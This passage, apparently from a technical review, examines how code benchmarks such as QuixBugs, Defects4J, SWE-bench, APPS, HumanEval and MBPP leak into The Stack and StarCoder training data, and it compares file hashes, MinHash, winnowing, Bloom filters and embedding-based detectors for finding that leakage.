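One reason for this difference is that BigCode and Hugging Face remove personal data. The StarPII model searches the files for names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and IP addresses. A program then replaces IP addresses with invented addresses and everything else with placeholders. If a benchmark file names its author in a comment, the training text no longer has the original hash, even though the solution below the comment may be unchanged.

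An auditor of version 3 should therefore search the `content_id` column rather than hash the text in the training set. Hugging Face assigns this identifier when it first decodes a file, before it removes personal data, so the column should still contain the hash of the unredacted text. The auditor can check this by comparing a few redacted files with their entries in the full release. If the identifiers don't match, the auditor can match the entries by repository name and file path instead.

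StarPII can also make mistakes, some of which may alter the benchmark item itself. For example, a task about checking email addresses needs sample addresses in its tests. If StarPII replaces them, the model trains on a damaged version of the task, even though the identifier still matches the original.

Hugging Face changes Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, explanations and results in one file, much more. For version 3's training set, it removes their results, images and some technical data. The full release keeps the original notebooks, so an auditor should search there first and then look for the same repository and path in the training set.

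For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues converted notebooks into scripts or into pairs of explanations and code. They started with 11 million notebooks, lost 3 million to errors, and had 4 million scripts after near-deduplication. They prepared another 4.6 million notebooks as pairs. None of these texts has the hash of the notebook it came from. If a student solved HumanEval problems in a notebook, the model may have been trained on every solution even though the original file has no match in the list of source code.

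StarCoder2's training data also included GitHub issues and pull requests, which are proposed changes with their discussions. Pull requests matter for SWE-bench because a single one can contain both a bug's description and its fix. Lozhkov and colleagues kept only a sample, with at most about 100 from each repository that had more than 1,000, so any particular fix from a large project was probably left out. If it was included, the list of file hashes doesn't show it.

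## Two searches for software benchmarks in The Stack

Two research teams searched The Stack for software benchmarks without using file hashes. Zhou and colleagues compared the text of benchmark items with the files in StarCoder's training data. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) checked whether The Stack contains the repositories that the items come from. For Defects4J, a widely used set of real bugs from Java projects, Zhou's team found 0.41% of the items, and Ramos and Canelas's team found 80% of the repositories. Both figures can be right because a corpus can contain a project without the particular code that a benchmark uses.

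### How Zhou and colleagues compared items with files

Zhou and colleagues chose StarCoder because its developers had published the model and its training data, and because other developers had built on it. The data are still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a newer language model, lists them among its sources.

The search covered 12 million Python files, 20 million Java files and 14 million C and C++ files. The Java, C and C++ numbers agree with those *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) reports for the data after near-deduplication and filtering. Zhou and colleagues therefore searched the files that StarCoder's developers selected for training, rather than all of The Stack.

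The 83 benchmarks consist of 36 sets of Python tasks, 27 of Java tasks and 20 of C or C++ tasks, with about 110,000 items in all. Checking every item against every file in its language would have taken about 1.7 trillion comparisons. Zhou and colleagues used MinHash-LSH with a similarity threshold of 0.7 to reduce these to 6,691 pairs.

Two annotators then placed each pair on a four-step scale from "Not Related" to "Exact Copies". Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.94. They counted 1,950 pairs as duplicates, which is 29% of the total, although the paper gives 28%. The manual check made a large difference for some benchmarks. For one set of Java code reviews, the annotators rejected all 1,330 pairs that the program had flagged.

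Nobody checked the pairs that the program didn't flag, so the number of missed leaks is unknown. The search was almost certain to miss short items copied into long files, because Jaccard similarity is low when an item is only a small part of a file. It could find even an unaltered copy only if the copy contained at least 70% of the file's distinct pairs of tokens. The published leakage rates are therefore lower bounds, especially for benchmarks whose items are single functions.

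### Leakage rates by benchmark

| Benchmark | Task | Leaked items | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Repair short Python programs | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | Recognise Java code that does the same thing | 508 of 912 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy | Repair bugs from Python projects | 55 of 501 | 11.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve GitHub issues | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| SWE-bench | Resolve GitHub issues | 220 of about 2,520 | 8.7% |
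| APPS | Solve programming problems | 108 of 10,000 | 1.1% (published as 10.8%) |
| Defects4J 2.0 | Repair bugs from Java projects | 2 of 483 | 0.41% |
| GitBug-Java | Repair recent bugs from Java projects | 0 of 199 | 0% |

Four variants of CodeEditorBench, a set of code-editing tasks, had leak rates between 7% and 11%. Most of the other benchmarks had very low rates, and 45 of the 83 had no confirmed leaks.

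A benchmark's leak rate can be low for reasons largely unrelated to how far the benchmark has spread. Li and colleagues had already used an earlier form of the StarCoder2 filter to remove files that matched HumanEval, MBPP, APPS or DS-1000. They removed 558 Python files, more than for any other language. Zhou and colleagues found only three HumanEval items and four MBPP items in the remaining files. Benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench, which collects contest problems from 2023 onwards, had no leaks because their items are newer than the code in the corpus.

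Zhou and colleagues give the wrong leak rate for APPS. They list 108 leaked items out of 10,000, which is 1.08%, but give the rate as 10.8%. That rate would require 1,080 leaked items, and the annotators confirmed only 193 pairs for APPS. The 10.8% figure would be correct if the search had covered only 1,000 of the problems, but the paper gives the size as 10,000.

### Averages and pooled rates

Zhou and colleagues summarise their results as average leakage rates of 4.8% for Python, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These are averages of the benchmarks' rates, so the 40 items of QuixBugs count as much as the 10,000 of APPS. Adding up the leaked items and dividing by the total number of items gives different results:

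| Language | Average of the rates | Leaked items | All items | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 4.8% | 606 | about 46,200 | 1.3% |
| Java | 2.8% | 817 | about 42,900 | 1.9% |
| C and C++ | 0.7% | 108 | about 21,600 | 0.5% |

Java has a higher pooled leakage rate than Python. QuixBugs alone contributes 2.8 percentage points to the Python average, which would be 2.0% without it. Overlap between benchmarks also distorts the pooled rates, which count the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified twice because they also belong to the full SWE-bench. A single benchmark can distort them too, as BigCloneBench accounts for 508 of the 817 Java leaks.

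QuixBugs also accounts for most of the difference between tasks. Zhou and colleagues report an average leakage rate of 12.5% for nine program-repair benchmarks and 0.62% for 33 code-generation benchmarks, and they conclude that leakage is a significant problem for program repair. Without QuixBugs, which leaked completely, the average for program repair is 1.5%, and most of that comes from BugsInPy. The data therefore do not show that repair benchmarks leak more in general.

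### Where the copies came from

Zhou and colleagues attribute the high rates to four causes:

1. The corpus contains a copy of the benchmark itself. This happened with QuixBugs, through the repository `PatrickShaw/QuixBugs`.
2. The corpus contains projects from which the benchmark took its code. Zhou and colleagues found six of the source projects of BugsInPy this way, and suspect the same for BigCloneBench.
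3. The benchmark uses problems from sites such as LeetCode, whose users post their solutions on GitHub. The APPS matches came partly from 36 repositories with "leetcode" in their names.
4. The corpus and the benchmark both use GitHub issues. This is their explanation for SWE-bench.

The evidence for the fourth cause is weak. StarCoder's training data do include GitHub issues, but Zhou and colleagues searched only the Python, Java and C/C++ files, so the SWE-bench matches must have been in Python source code. They more likely arose because the corpus contains the projects that SWE-bench draws on, as with BugsInPy. The issues may also have leaked, but this search couldn't have found them.

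BigCloneBench's leak may also have a different cause. Of its 508 leaked items, 504 came from one repository, `cragkhit/elasticsearch`. Zhou and colleagues suggest that BigCloneBench includes code from Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, and that the repository is a copy of it. They couldn't check this because the download link for BigCloneBench's source collection had expired.

Another possible explanation is that the repository contains files Chaiyong Ragkhitwetsagul used to test Siamese, a search engine for copied code that he presented in a 2019 paper. The repository owner's name matches his e-mail name, and he and his colleagues tested Siamese on BigCloneBench. Siamese runs on Elasticsearch, and the installation instructions in UCL-CREST's *Siamese* begin with downloading Elasticsearch.

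The similarity threshold somewhat supports this explanation. If BigCloneBench's items are single methods, files that match them at 0.7 can contain little else. Such files would be normal in a collection of test cases but unusual in the source code of a search engine, where one file often has many methods. None of this proves where the files came from, but if the explanation is right, BigCloneBench was leaked by direct copying, as QuixBugs was.

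Three repositories account for 43% of the confirmed pairs: `cragkhit/elasticsearch` with 509, `sgholamian/log-aware-clone-detection` with 229 and `PatrickShaw/QuixBugs` with 92. The second is probably the source of the leaks in LogBench, a benchmark for writing log statements, whose two versions have 234 pairs in total.

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to exclude repositories whose names or descriptions mention a benchmark. A name search would find `PatrickShaw/QuixBugs` but miss `cragkhit/elasticsearch`.

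### Which results file hashes would have reproduced

Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the duplicates were exact copies. The annotators labeled these separately, but the leakage rates combine them with code that is merely equivalent. The label was also looser than a hash match. The sources of the matches give a rough idea of what a hash search would have found.

QuixBugs is the clearest case. Users following the repository's instructions clone it, so a hash search would probably have found most of the programs in The Stack and shown which versions it contains. The similarity search found 84 pairs for the 40 programs, about two each. This could mean that the training data included both versions of many programs, or that both versions of a program matched the one file left after near-deduplication.

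The counts for QuixBugs also differ. Zhou and colleagues attribute 92 confirmed pairs to the clone but list only 84 for the whole benchmark. At least eight files in the clone must therefore have matched items from other benchmarks, which is plausible because QuixBugs consists of classic algorithms.

For BigCloneBench, the result depends on how the files in `cragkhit/elasticsearch` were made. If they are the benchmark's original files, their hashes match. If they are single methods cut out of longer files, an auditor would have to cut the methods in exactly the same way, including line breaks, to get matching hashes.

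A hash search would find only some of the leaks in BugsInPy and SWE-bench, because it can match a file only if the auditor hashes the same version that was in the corpus. It would find almost nothing for APPS and CodeEditorBench, because a LeetCode user's solution normally has its own comments and layout, and the benchmarks store their solutions in data records rather than in separate source files.

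QuixBugs and BigCloneBench together account for 548 of the roughly 1,530 leaked items. Even if all the files in these two benchmarks were unaltered, a hash search would have found little more than a third of the leaks, plus some files from BugsInPy and SWE-bench.

### The 4.9-fold gap on APPS

The paper's evidence that leakage raises scores comes from APPS. Zhou and colleagues divided the 5,000 problems in its test set into leaked and non-leaked ones and ran three sizes of StarCoder on both groups:

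| Model | Leaked, pass@1 | Leaked, pass@3 | Not leaked, pass@1 | Not leaked, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-7B | 4.4% | 13.3% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| StarCoder-3B | 3.7% | 11.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| StarCoder-1B | 3.7% | 11.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

In the paper's main result, the largest model's pass@1 is 4.9 times higher on leaked problems. The paper doesn't give the number of leaked problems in the test set, but the reported percentages narrow it to two possibilities if each model made three attempts at each problem. Pass@3 is then the share of problems solved at least once. The group can have at most 108 problems, and within that limit only 45 or 90 problems can produce both 13.3% and 11.1%. The smaller number is more likely, since the test set is half of APPS and should contain about half of its leaks.

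StarCoder-7B solved six of the 45 problems, and each of the smaller models solved five. The pass@1 scores show that each solved problem had only one correct program among its three attempts, so StarCoder-7B's 4.4% represents six correct programs out of 135.

The model solved six of the 45 leaked problems. It would have solved about one at its rate for non-leaked problems, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the solve rate on leaked problems is about 6% to 26%, or roughly three to twelve times the rate for non-leaked problems.

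The gap could also arise if the leaked problems were easier. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the two groups within APPS's three difficulty levels (introductory, interview and competition), and the leaked solutions came largely from repositories where people practise for job interviews. The smaller models' results also fit this explanation. StarCoder-7B solved more than twice as many non-leaked problems as StarCoder-1B, but only one more leaked problem. A handful of very easy leaked problems that even a small model can solve could explain this pattern, but so could memorised short solutions.

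The leak also included only part of each benchmark item. Li and colleagues had removed files containing APPS problem descriptions, so the remaining matches were presumably solutions without the original text. A model would have had to connect a solution to its problem through a file name or a comment.

A better test would compare leaked and non-leaked problems of the same difficulty from the same website. Running a model that had not seen the solutions would also help. If that model also did better on the leaked problems, they would be easier.

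### Looking up whole repositories

Ramos and colleagues looked up the repositories behind five bug benchmarks in three versions of The Stack. They used "Am I in The Stack", BigCode's tool for developers to check whether the dataset includes their code. The percentages they report correspond to small whole numbers; the 94.1% for BugsInPy, for instance, is 16 of its 17 projects. The last column gives the results of Zhou and colleagues for comparison.

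| Benchmark | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Leaked items in StarCoder's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.41% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8.7% (full set), 10.6% (Verified) |
| BugsInPy | 16 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 11.0% |
| GitBug-Java | 33 of 54 | 23 of 54 | 21 of 54 | 0% |
| BugsC++ | 14 of 23 | 14 of 23 | 15 of 23 | Not searched |

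With so few repositories, a single one can change the result a lot. The 80% for Defects4J would be 60% if one more project were missing. The lookup results also seem to contain errors. The number for BugsC++ went up from version 2.0 to version 2.1, even though BigCode made version 2.1 by removing repositories from version 2.0. A renamed repository could cause such an error if the tool searches by name.

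### Why the two counts differ

The most important difference is what the researchers counted. A repository lookup gives one result for a whole project, which then applies to every bug in it. The version of Defects4J that Ramos and colleagues used has 438 bugs from five projects, or almost 90 per project on average. SWE-bench Lite has 300 items from 12 projects, an average of 25 each. If The Stack contains one file from a project but not the file with the bug, the project still counts as present.

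Changes to files over time explain another part of the gap. Defects4J was first released in 2014, and BigCode began cloning repositories for The Stack in November 2021, so developers had at least seven years to edit, move or delete the repaired code from that first release. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found a similar gap in version 2 of The Stack, which contained neither the buggy nor the fixed code for two-thirds of their pairs from public Java projects.

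Later edits alone probably can't explain why the program flagged only two pairs for Defects4J. A large file often keeps most of its text for years, so comparing whole files should have produced many similar pairs, even if the annotators then rejected most of them, as happened with SWE-bench. There, the program flagged 2,175 pairs and the annotators accepted 221. Many of the rejected pairs may well be other versions of the same files.

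A more likely reason is the size of the items compared. Researchers often work with the Defects4J bugs that lie within a single function, one of the categories in *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* (2025), a study of program repair. If Zhou and colleagues compared single functions with whole Java files, nearly all the copies, even exact ones, would have scored below the 0.7 threshold. The 0.41% would then mostly reflect the search method, and Defects4J could have leaked much more than that.

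Ramos and colleagues also used version 1.5 of Defects4J, while Zhou and colleagues used version 2.0. *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* counts 391 bugs in version 1.2 and 438 new ones in version 2.0. Zhou and colleagues list 483 items, which matches neither number nor their sum. If 483 is a misprint for 438, they searched only for the new bugs, and the two studies may have had few bugs in common.

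StarCoder's developers trained it on a filtered and deduplicated part of version 1.2 of The Stack, whereas Ramos and colleagues looked at versions 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1. The difference matters most for GitBug-Java, whose bugs come from changes developers made in 2023. BigCode finished cloning repositories for version 1 in June 2022, so the fixes could not have been in StarCoder's data, even though 33 of the benchmark's 54 repositories were in version 1.0. Version 2 uses an archive copy from September 2023, which could contain some of the fixes, so a result of 0% for StarCoder doesn't apply to StarCoder2.

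For SWE-bench, the gap is smaller but has the same causes. Almost all of its projects are in The Stack, and the annotators confirmed leaks for about one item in eleven. That rate also depends on when BigCode took its snapshot. Some of the fixes date from 2017, so the repaired files had up to five years to change before the snapshot. Fixes made after June 2022 can't be in version 1 of The Stack.

An auditor could settle much of this by hashing the successive versions of each Defects4J file, as with SWE-bench. The size of the function wouldn't matter, because each hash covers a whole file. The result would show which projects in The Stack contain the repaired code and which contain only other files.

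### Whether models could reproduce the fixes

Ramos and colleagues also tested nine open models, released between 2022 and 2024, for signs of memorisation. They took the repaired file for each bug, removed files that overlapped by more than 85%, and compared the rest with 250 Java and 250 Python files from GitHub repositories created in 2024. Each repository had at least 100 stars, and the researchers tried to exclude any that reused older code.

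Their first measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. It shows how well a model predicts each token x from the tokens before it:

NLL = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

e^(−NLL) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens, so an NLL of zero means that it gave every correct token a probability of 100%. Salesforce's CodeGen-Multi had an NLL of 0.15 on Defects4J, which corresponds to a mean probability of 86%, and an NLL of 0.85 on new Java files, which corresponds to 43%.

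The second measure, 5-gram accuracy, tests whether the model can continue a file exactly. The researchers gave the model the text up to a certain point and counted a success only if its next five tokens all matched the original.

| Model | NLL, Defects4J | NLL, GitBug-Java | NLL, new Java | 5-gram, Defects4J | 5-gram, GitBug-Java | 5-gram, new Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 82% | 55% | 48% |
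| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 51% | 45% | 41% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 51% | 47% | 47% |

CodeGen-Multi had memorised parts of Defects4J. Given the first lines of a function from one of the repaired files, it reproduced the next dozen lines word for word, including the comments. They contain a check for missing values that appears to be the fix. The model also did well on SWE-bench Lite, where its 5-gram accuracy was 65%, compared with 42% on new Python files. SWE-bench came out after CodeGen-Multi, but many of the fixes from its projects were already public.

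Ramos and colleagues write that Defects4J had the lowest NLL for every model, but in their full results a C++ or Python set was slightly lower for four of the nine. Among the three Java sets, Defects4J was lowest for all nine.

They conclude that newer models trained on more text, such as Llama 3.1, show much less memorisation. The evidence for this is mixed. Defects4J was only slightly more predictable than GitBug-Java for Llama 3.1 70B, but the model's NLL on new Java files was almost twice as high as on Defects4J. The new files may just be harder to predict, because they come from less established projects. The comparison with GitBug-Java is probably fairer, but some of that benchmark's code may also have been in the training data.

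A statistical analysis in the same paper doesn't support the conclusion either. With each additional trillion tokens of training, NLL fell by 0.014 and 5-gram accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points, on average across all the sets of files. Taken alone, this would suggest more memorisation, not less, but the average includes the new files, so it may only mean that models with more training predict code better in general.

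Neither measure shows whether a model was trained on the fix. A buggy file and its repaired version usually differ in only a few lines, so a model that had memorised only the buggy file would still score very well on the repaired one. The 5-gram test, like file hashes, is also sensitive to formatting. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B put a line break after an opening bracket where the original had none, and the test counted the otherwise correct continuation as a failure.

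Later studies have used these results to defend Defects4J. *ASAD* (2026), which tests repair agents based on Llama 3 and Mistral models, cites them as evidence that the risk of leakage is low for these models. It also argues that a model that had memorised the solutions should repair nearly every bug, whereas the best result was 32.5%. This rules out a model that remembers all the fixes, but some successful repairs could still come from memory. *BloomAPR* (2025) found that newer models could often recall the cause of a Defects4J bug and reconstruct its fix from very few clues, although they rarely reproduced the fix exactly.

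The strongest evidence of memorisation, from CodeGen-Multi, also has no direct connection to The Stack. The model came out in March 2022, eight months before The Stack, so its developers must have got the Defects4J code elsewhere. StarCoder2 is the model in the table whose training code is known to come from The Stack. Version 2 of The Stack contains four of the five Defects4J projects, but StarCoder2's 5-gram accuracy on the benchmark was only four percentage points higher than on new Java files.

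## HumanEval and MBPP, where solutions are fragments or rewrites

HumanEval and MBPP ask for short Python functions, which are rarely stored in files of their own. File hashes miss a solution that was pasted into a longer file, as copied solutions may be, and they also miss one by someone who solved the same problem independently and wrote it differently. Researchers have therefore compared smaller pieces of code, the structure of programs, or the meaning of tasks. These searches find many more matches, but some are functions that almost anyone would write.

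### Finding a pasted function

If someone pastes a 60-token solution into a file, bringing the file to 1,000 tokens, the solution has 56 five-token shingles and the file has 996. Their Jaccard similarity is at most about 6%, and MinHash-LSH with 25 bands of 10 hash values each would have less than a one in a hundred billion chance of pairing them.

A better measure for fragments is containment, the share of the solution's shingles that also occur in the file. It is 100% for an unaltered paste, however long the file is. But measuring it across a corpus requires a very large index, because the corpus contains almost as many five-token shingles as tokens.

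Winnowing, which Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken introduced in 2003 to detect plagiarism, keeps only some of the hashes:

1. Hash every run of k consecutive tokens in a file.
2. Go through every window of w consecutive hashes.
3. Keep the smallest hash in each window, or the last of them if several are equally small.

Two files that share a passage of at least w + k − 1 tokens always share a kept hash. Such a passage contains at least w consecutive, overlapping runs of k tokens, enough to fill a window. That window has the same hashes in both files, so the program keeps the same hash from each.

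With k = 25 and w = 36, the guarantee covers passages of 60 tokens, such as the pasted solution. Winnowing keeps 2/(w + 1) of the hashes on average, so the 1,000-token file needs about 53 hashes instead of 976. The guarantee holds only for unaltered text. Renaming a variable that occurs at least once in every 25 tokens changes every run. A program can avoid this by replacing all names with the same symbol before hashing, but then unrelated functions with the same structure also match.

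### Data Portraits and Bloom filters

*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) describes a more compact index, which Al-Kaswan and colleagues used to search for bug fixes. It is built from consecutive 50-character blocks, which guarantees a match for any copied passage of at least 99 characters. Winnowing with the same guarantee would keep about twice as many hashes. A shorter passage matches only if it contains a whole block. For a passage of L characters, where L is between 50 and 98, the probability of a match is (L − 49)/50, so a pasted solution of 75 characters has a 52% chance of matching.

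The tool stores the blocks in a Bloom filter, an array of m bits that all start at 0. For each block, h hash functions select h positions, and the tool sets those bits to 1. To look up a string, the tool computes its positions the same way and checks the bits. If any bit is 0, the corpus has no such block. If all are 1, the corpus probably has it, but other blocks may have set the same bits.

After the program has stored n blocks, a given bit is still 0 with a probability of about e^(−hn/m). The probability of a false match is therefore

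p ≈ (1 − e^(−hn/m))^h

Marone and Van Durme used about 14 bits per block. With ten hash functions, which is close to the best number for this size, each bit has a 0.51 probability of being 1, so the false-positive rate p is 0.51^10, or about 0.0012. They had aimed for 0.001 and measured 0.0007 on newspaper articles newer than The Pile, a large text corpus from 2020.

False matches add up because an auditor has to test every position in a solution. A 300-character solution has 251 runs of 50 characters, so at a false-match rate of 0.001 per run, the chance of at least one false match is 22%. A real copy of that length produces several matches exactly 50 characters apart. Two false matches with that spacing occur in only about one in 5,000 such solutions, so an auditor can largely ignore isolated matches.

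A larger filter has fewer false matches of this kind, but it doesn't help with strings that different people write independently. In a large part of The Pile, 1.6% of the 50-character strings also occurred elsewhere, compared with 7.5% of 25-character strings and 79% of 10-character strings. Shorter blocks would catch shorter fragments, but most of the matches would be meaningless. Li and colleagues warn that, even with 50-character strings, the portrait of StarCoder's training data doesn't filter out common or generic code.

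That portrait takes up 26 gigabytes, about 3% of the data's size. It is of little use for checking HumanEval. The reference solution `return len(string)` has 18 characters, so it is too short to contain a block. The task texts are usually longer and more distinctive, but Li and colleagues had already removed files that matched the benchmark. A match also doesn't identify the file or show how many copies there are, so the auditor has to look up the passage in the separate full-text index that Li and colleagues provide.

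### Searching by text and by program structure

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two collections of code for the reference solutions to all 164 HumanEval items and the 500 items in MBPP's test set. The collections were 60 gigabytes of Python from StarCoder's training data and the roughly 100-gigabyte GitHub part of The Pile.

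They first moved a window of the solution's length over the corpus, one character at a time, and compared the text in the window with the solution. Their measure, Levenshtein similarity, depends on how many characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Identical texts score 100. Because the window is only as long as the solution, the rest of the file doesn't lower the score.

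For the 500 best matches per item, the researchers also compared program structure with Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs. Dolos converts each program into a syntax tree, which shows how loops, conditions and calls fit together but omits the names of variables and functions. It then scores each pair of programs by how many pieces their trees share. The final score for a match is the higher of the Dolos score and the score from the earlier comparison.

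Each measure finds matches that the other misses. One MBPP solution appears in The Stack almost word for word, but with most of its lines commented out. Its text score is 91 and its structure score is 0, because comments aren't part of a program's structure. Another MBPP solution, which checks whether all the numbers in a list are different, matches a function called `is_simple` that does the same for a graph. Its text score is 79 and its structure score is 93.

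Comparing code structure across all the Python data would have taken an estimated 520,000 processor hours for MBPP alone, or about 59 years on a single processor. Selecting candidates by text first made the search feasible, but it meant that rewrites sharing little text with the original were never compared by structure.

Riddell and colleagues counted an item as seen if its best match scored 100:

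| Corpus | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 31 of 164 (18.9%) | 104 of 500 (20.8%) |
| The Pile | 20 of 164 (12.2%) | 18 of 500 (3.6%) |

A score of 100 doesn't mean the programs do the same thing. MBPP's solution for the last digit of a number, `n % 10`, scored 100 against `b << 1`, which doubles a number. HumanEval's solution for multiplying the last digits of two numbers matched a line that compares two differences. The structure score evidently ignores some operators and constants, which may be all that distinguishes one single-line function from another. Riddell and colleagues describe their counts as a minimum because each problem has other correct solutions they didn't search for, but false matches like these raise the counts.

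### Whether models do better on matched items

Riddell and colleagues then ranked the items by their average similarity to the ten best matches in each model's training data. The table compares the models' pass@1 on the most similar tenth of items and the least similar tenth. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so only the differences between the groups still matter.

| Model | MBPP, most similar | MBPP, least similar | HumanEval, most similar | HumanEval, least similar |
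|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 72% | 22% | 75% | 31% |
| Pythia 12B | 40% | 8% | 56% | 0% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B | 48% | 6% | 63% | 0% |

The gaps are large, but simple functions are both easier to write and more likely to have close matches. Also, a tenth of HumanEval is only about 16 problems.

To separate difficulty from exposure, the researchers also tested a model trained on other data, a kind of control that the APPS comparison by Zhou and colleagues lacks. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP items with a perfect match in The Stack and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, which was trained on The Pile, solved 11.5% of the same 104 items, compared with 19.6% of the whole test set. If the 104 items were just easier, CodeGen-NL should have done better on them too.

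However, the paper's data for this control are inconsistent. According to the paper, only two MBPP items have perfect matches in both corpora, but its lists of items with at least ten perfect matches share three, including the one-line function that returns the smallest number in a list. CodeGen-NL also did worse than usual on this group, which is odd given how many of the functions are trivial. Mixed-up item numbers could explain both problems, although nothing in the paper confirms this. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is only moderate evidence that exposure raised the scores.

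HumanEval offers no such control, because 16 of the 20 items with perfect matches in The Pile also have them in The Stack.

Riddell and colleagues also removed all items with a match above 80 and found that StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia on MBPP shrank from 23.8 to 13.9 percentage points. They removed different items for each model, depending on its training data, so the smaller gap compares scores on different sets of items.

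Some items remained unsolved even though their solutions had ten or more perfect matches. One task is to compute the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on. The Stack contains the reference solution word for word, but StarCoderBase wrote a loop that adds up every number below n. A function in the training data may not help if no nearby text resembles the task description.

### Paraphrases and a language model as judge

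In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) looked for rewrites by comparing meaning. Their detector converts each benchmark item and training sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then finds the training samples whose embeddings are closest to each item's and uses a strong language model, such as GPT-4, to check whether they are rephrased versions of the item.

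Yang and colleagues found matches for 21 HumanEval items in CodeAlpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. One match was the task of adding up the numbers from 1 to n. HumanEval's reference solution is a single line, `return sum(range(n + 1))`, while CodeAlpaca's version is worded differently and uses a loop. Generated data like this need not have come from any public source file, so a code archive may contain no file to compare it with.

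To test the detector, the researchers mixed 100 paraphrased HumanEval items with 100 random pairs. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are correct) with recall (the share of true pairs that the detector flags). The detector scored 0.995 on Python paraphrases and 0.974 on translations into C, while a search for shared ten-word sequences scored 0 on both. But random pairs are easy to reject, so the test didn't measure whether the detector could tell a paraphrase from a similar but different task.

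Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on paraphrased HumanEval problems. The pass@1 of CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above the 67.0% that GPT-4 achieved at the time. Training on translations into C raised it only to 48.2%, while training on a mixture of five languages raised it to 67.1%. These scores are now dated, and the experiment was extreme because each model trained on rewritten versions of the whole test, but it shows that removing every shared string from the training data isn't enough to protect a benchmark.

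The later experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues found smaller effects. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten solutions to half of MBPP, which raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on that half (rounded to 9 in the paper's summary) and by 7.2 on the unseen half. Training on exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the half used for training and by 2.4 on the unseen half. Each score has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the gains on the unseen half are uncertain. Training on the MBPP rewrites also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of what the model learned carried over to other short functions. Training on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings had little effect.

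### Detectors from 2026

Deciding whether two tasks are "the same" leaves out many intermediate cases. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, use four grades instead:

| Grade | Benchmark task | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | Return the maximum of a list | Find the largest number in an array |
| Nearly identical | Return the maximum of a list | Return the maximum and its index |
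| Shared logic | Return the longest string, with a rule for ties | Print the longest string |
| Unrelated | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path in a graph |

In TRACER, a language model rewrites all the task descriptions in a common format. TRACER then compares their embeddings and treats pairs with a similarity of 0.9 or more as functionally identical and pairs with 0.6 or less as unrelated. A language model grades the pairs in between. The last step discards pairs in which either task is trivial, such as adding up a list.

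The researchers labelled 540 pairs by hand, taking the benchmark tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench and the training tasks from three fine-tuning datasets. To compare TRACER with older detectors, they counted the first three grades as contamination:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Riddell and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
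| Yang and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Di and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Yang and colleagues' detector has low recall largely because the test defines contamination more broadly than the detector does. Of the 265 contaminated pairs, 128 shared only their logic, and a detector that looks for rephrased items should reject most of these. Yang and colleagues' detector flagged about 45 pairs, more than the 29 functionally identical pairs in the test. The comparison also favours TRACER because the same researchers wrote the definitions for both the labels and the tool.

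TRACER compares task descriptions, which most source files don't have, so it suits fine-tuning data better than a corpus like The Stack. Grading 13,489 pairs with GPT-5 cost about $129, so the method depends on the embeddings to discard nearly all other pairs first.

Spiesberger and colleagues also combined embeddings with a language model, but searched far more text. For 90% of the MBPP items, the training sample with the closest embedding was a semantic duplicate. They found a duplicate for every item by checking the 100 closest samples in each of five datasets, which gave each item up to 500 chances of a false match. If the language model wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, independently of each other, 99% of the items would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. The researchers reduced this risk by rechecking the flagged pairs with a stronger model.

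All the usual filters together removed only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates. The best single filter, a search for shared 50-character strings, removed 0.27%, and MinHash combined with shared 13-word sequences removed none. Data Portraits also uses 50-character strings, so it would presumably miss nearly all of these rewrites too.

### Why the HumanEval rates differ

Published estimates of how much of HumanEval appears in training data differ by a factor of ten:

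| Study | Corpus | Comparison | Items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | StarCoder's Python data, 12 million files | Item with whole file, similarity of 0.7 and human check | 3 (1.8%) |
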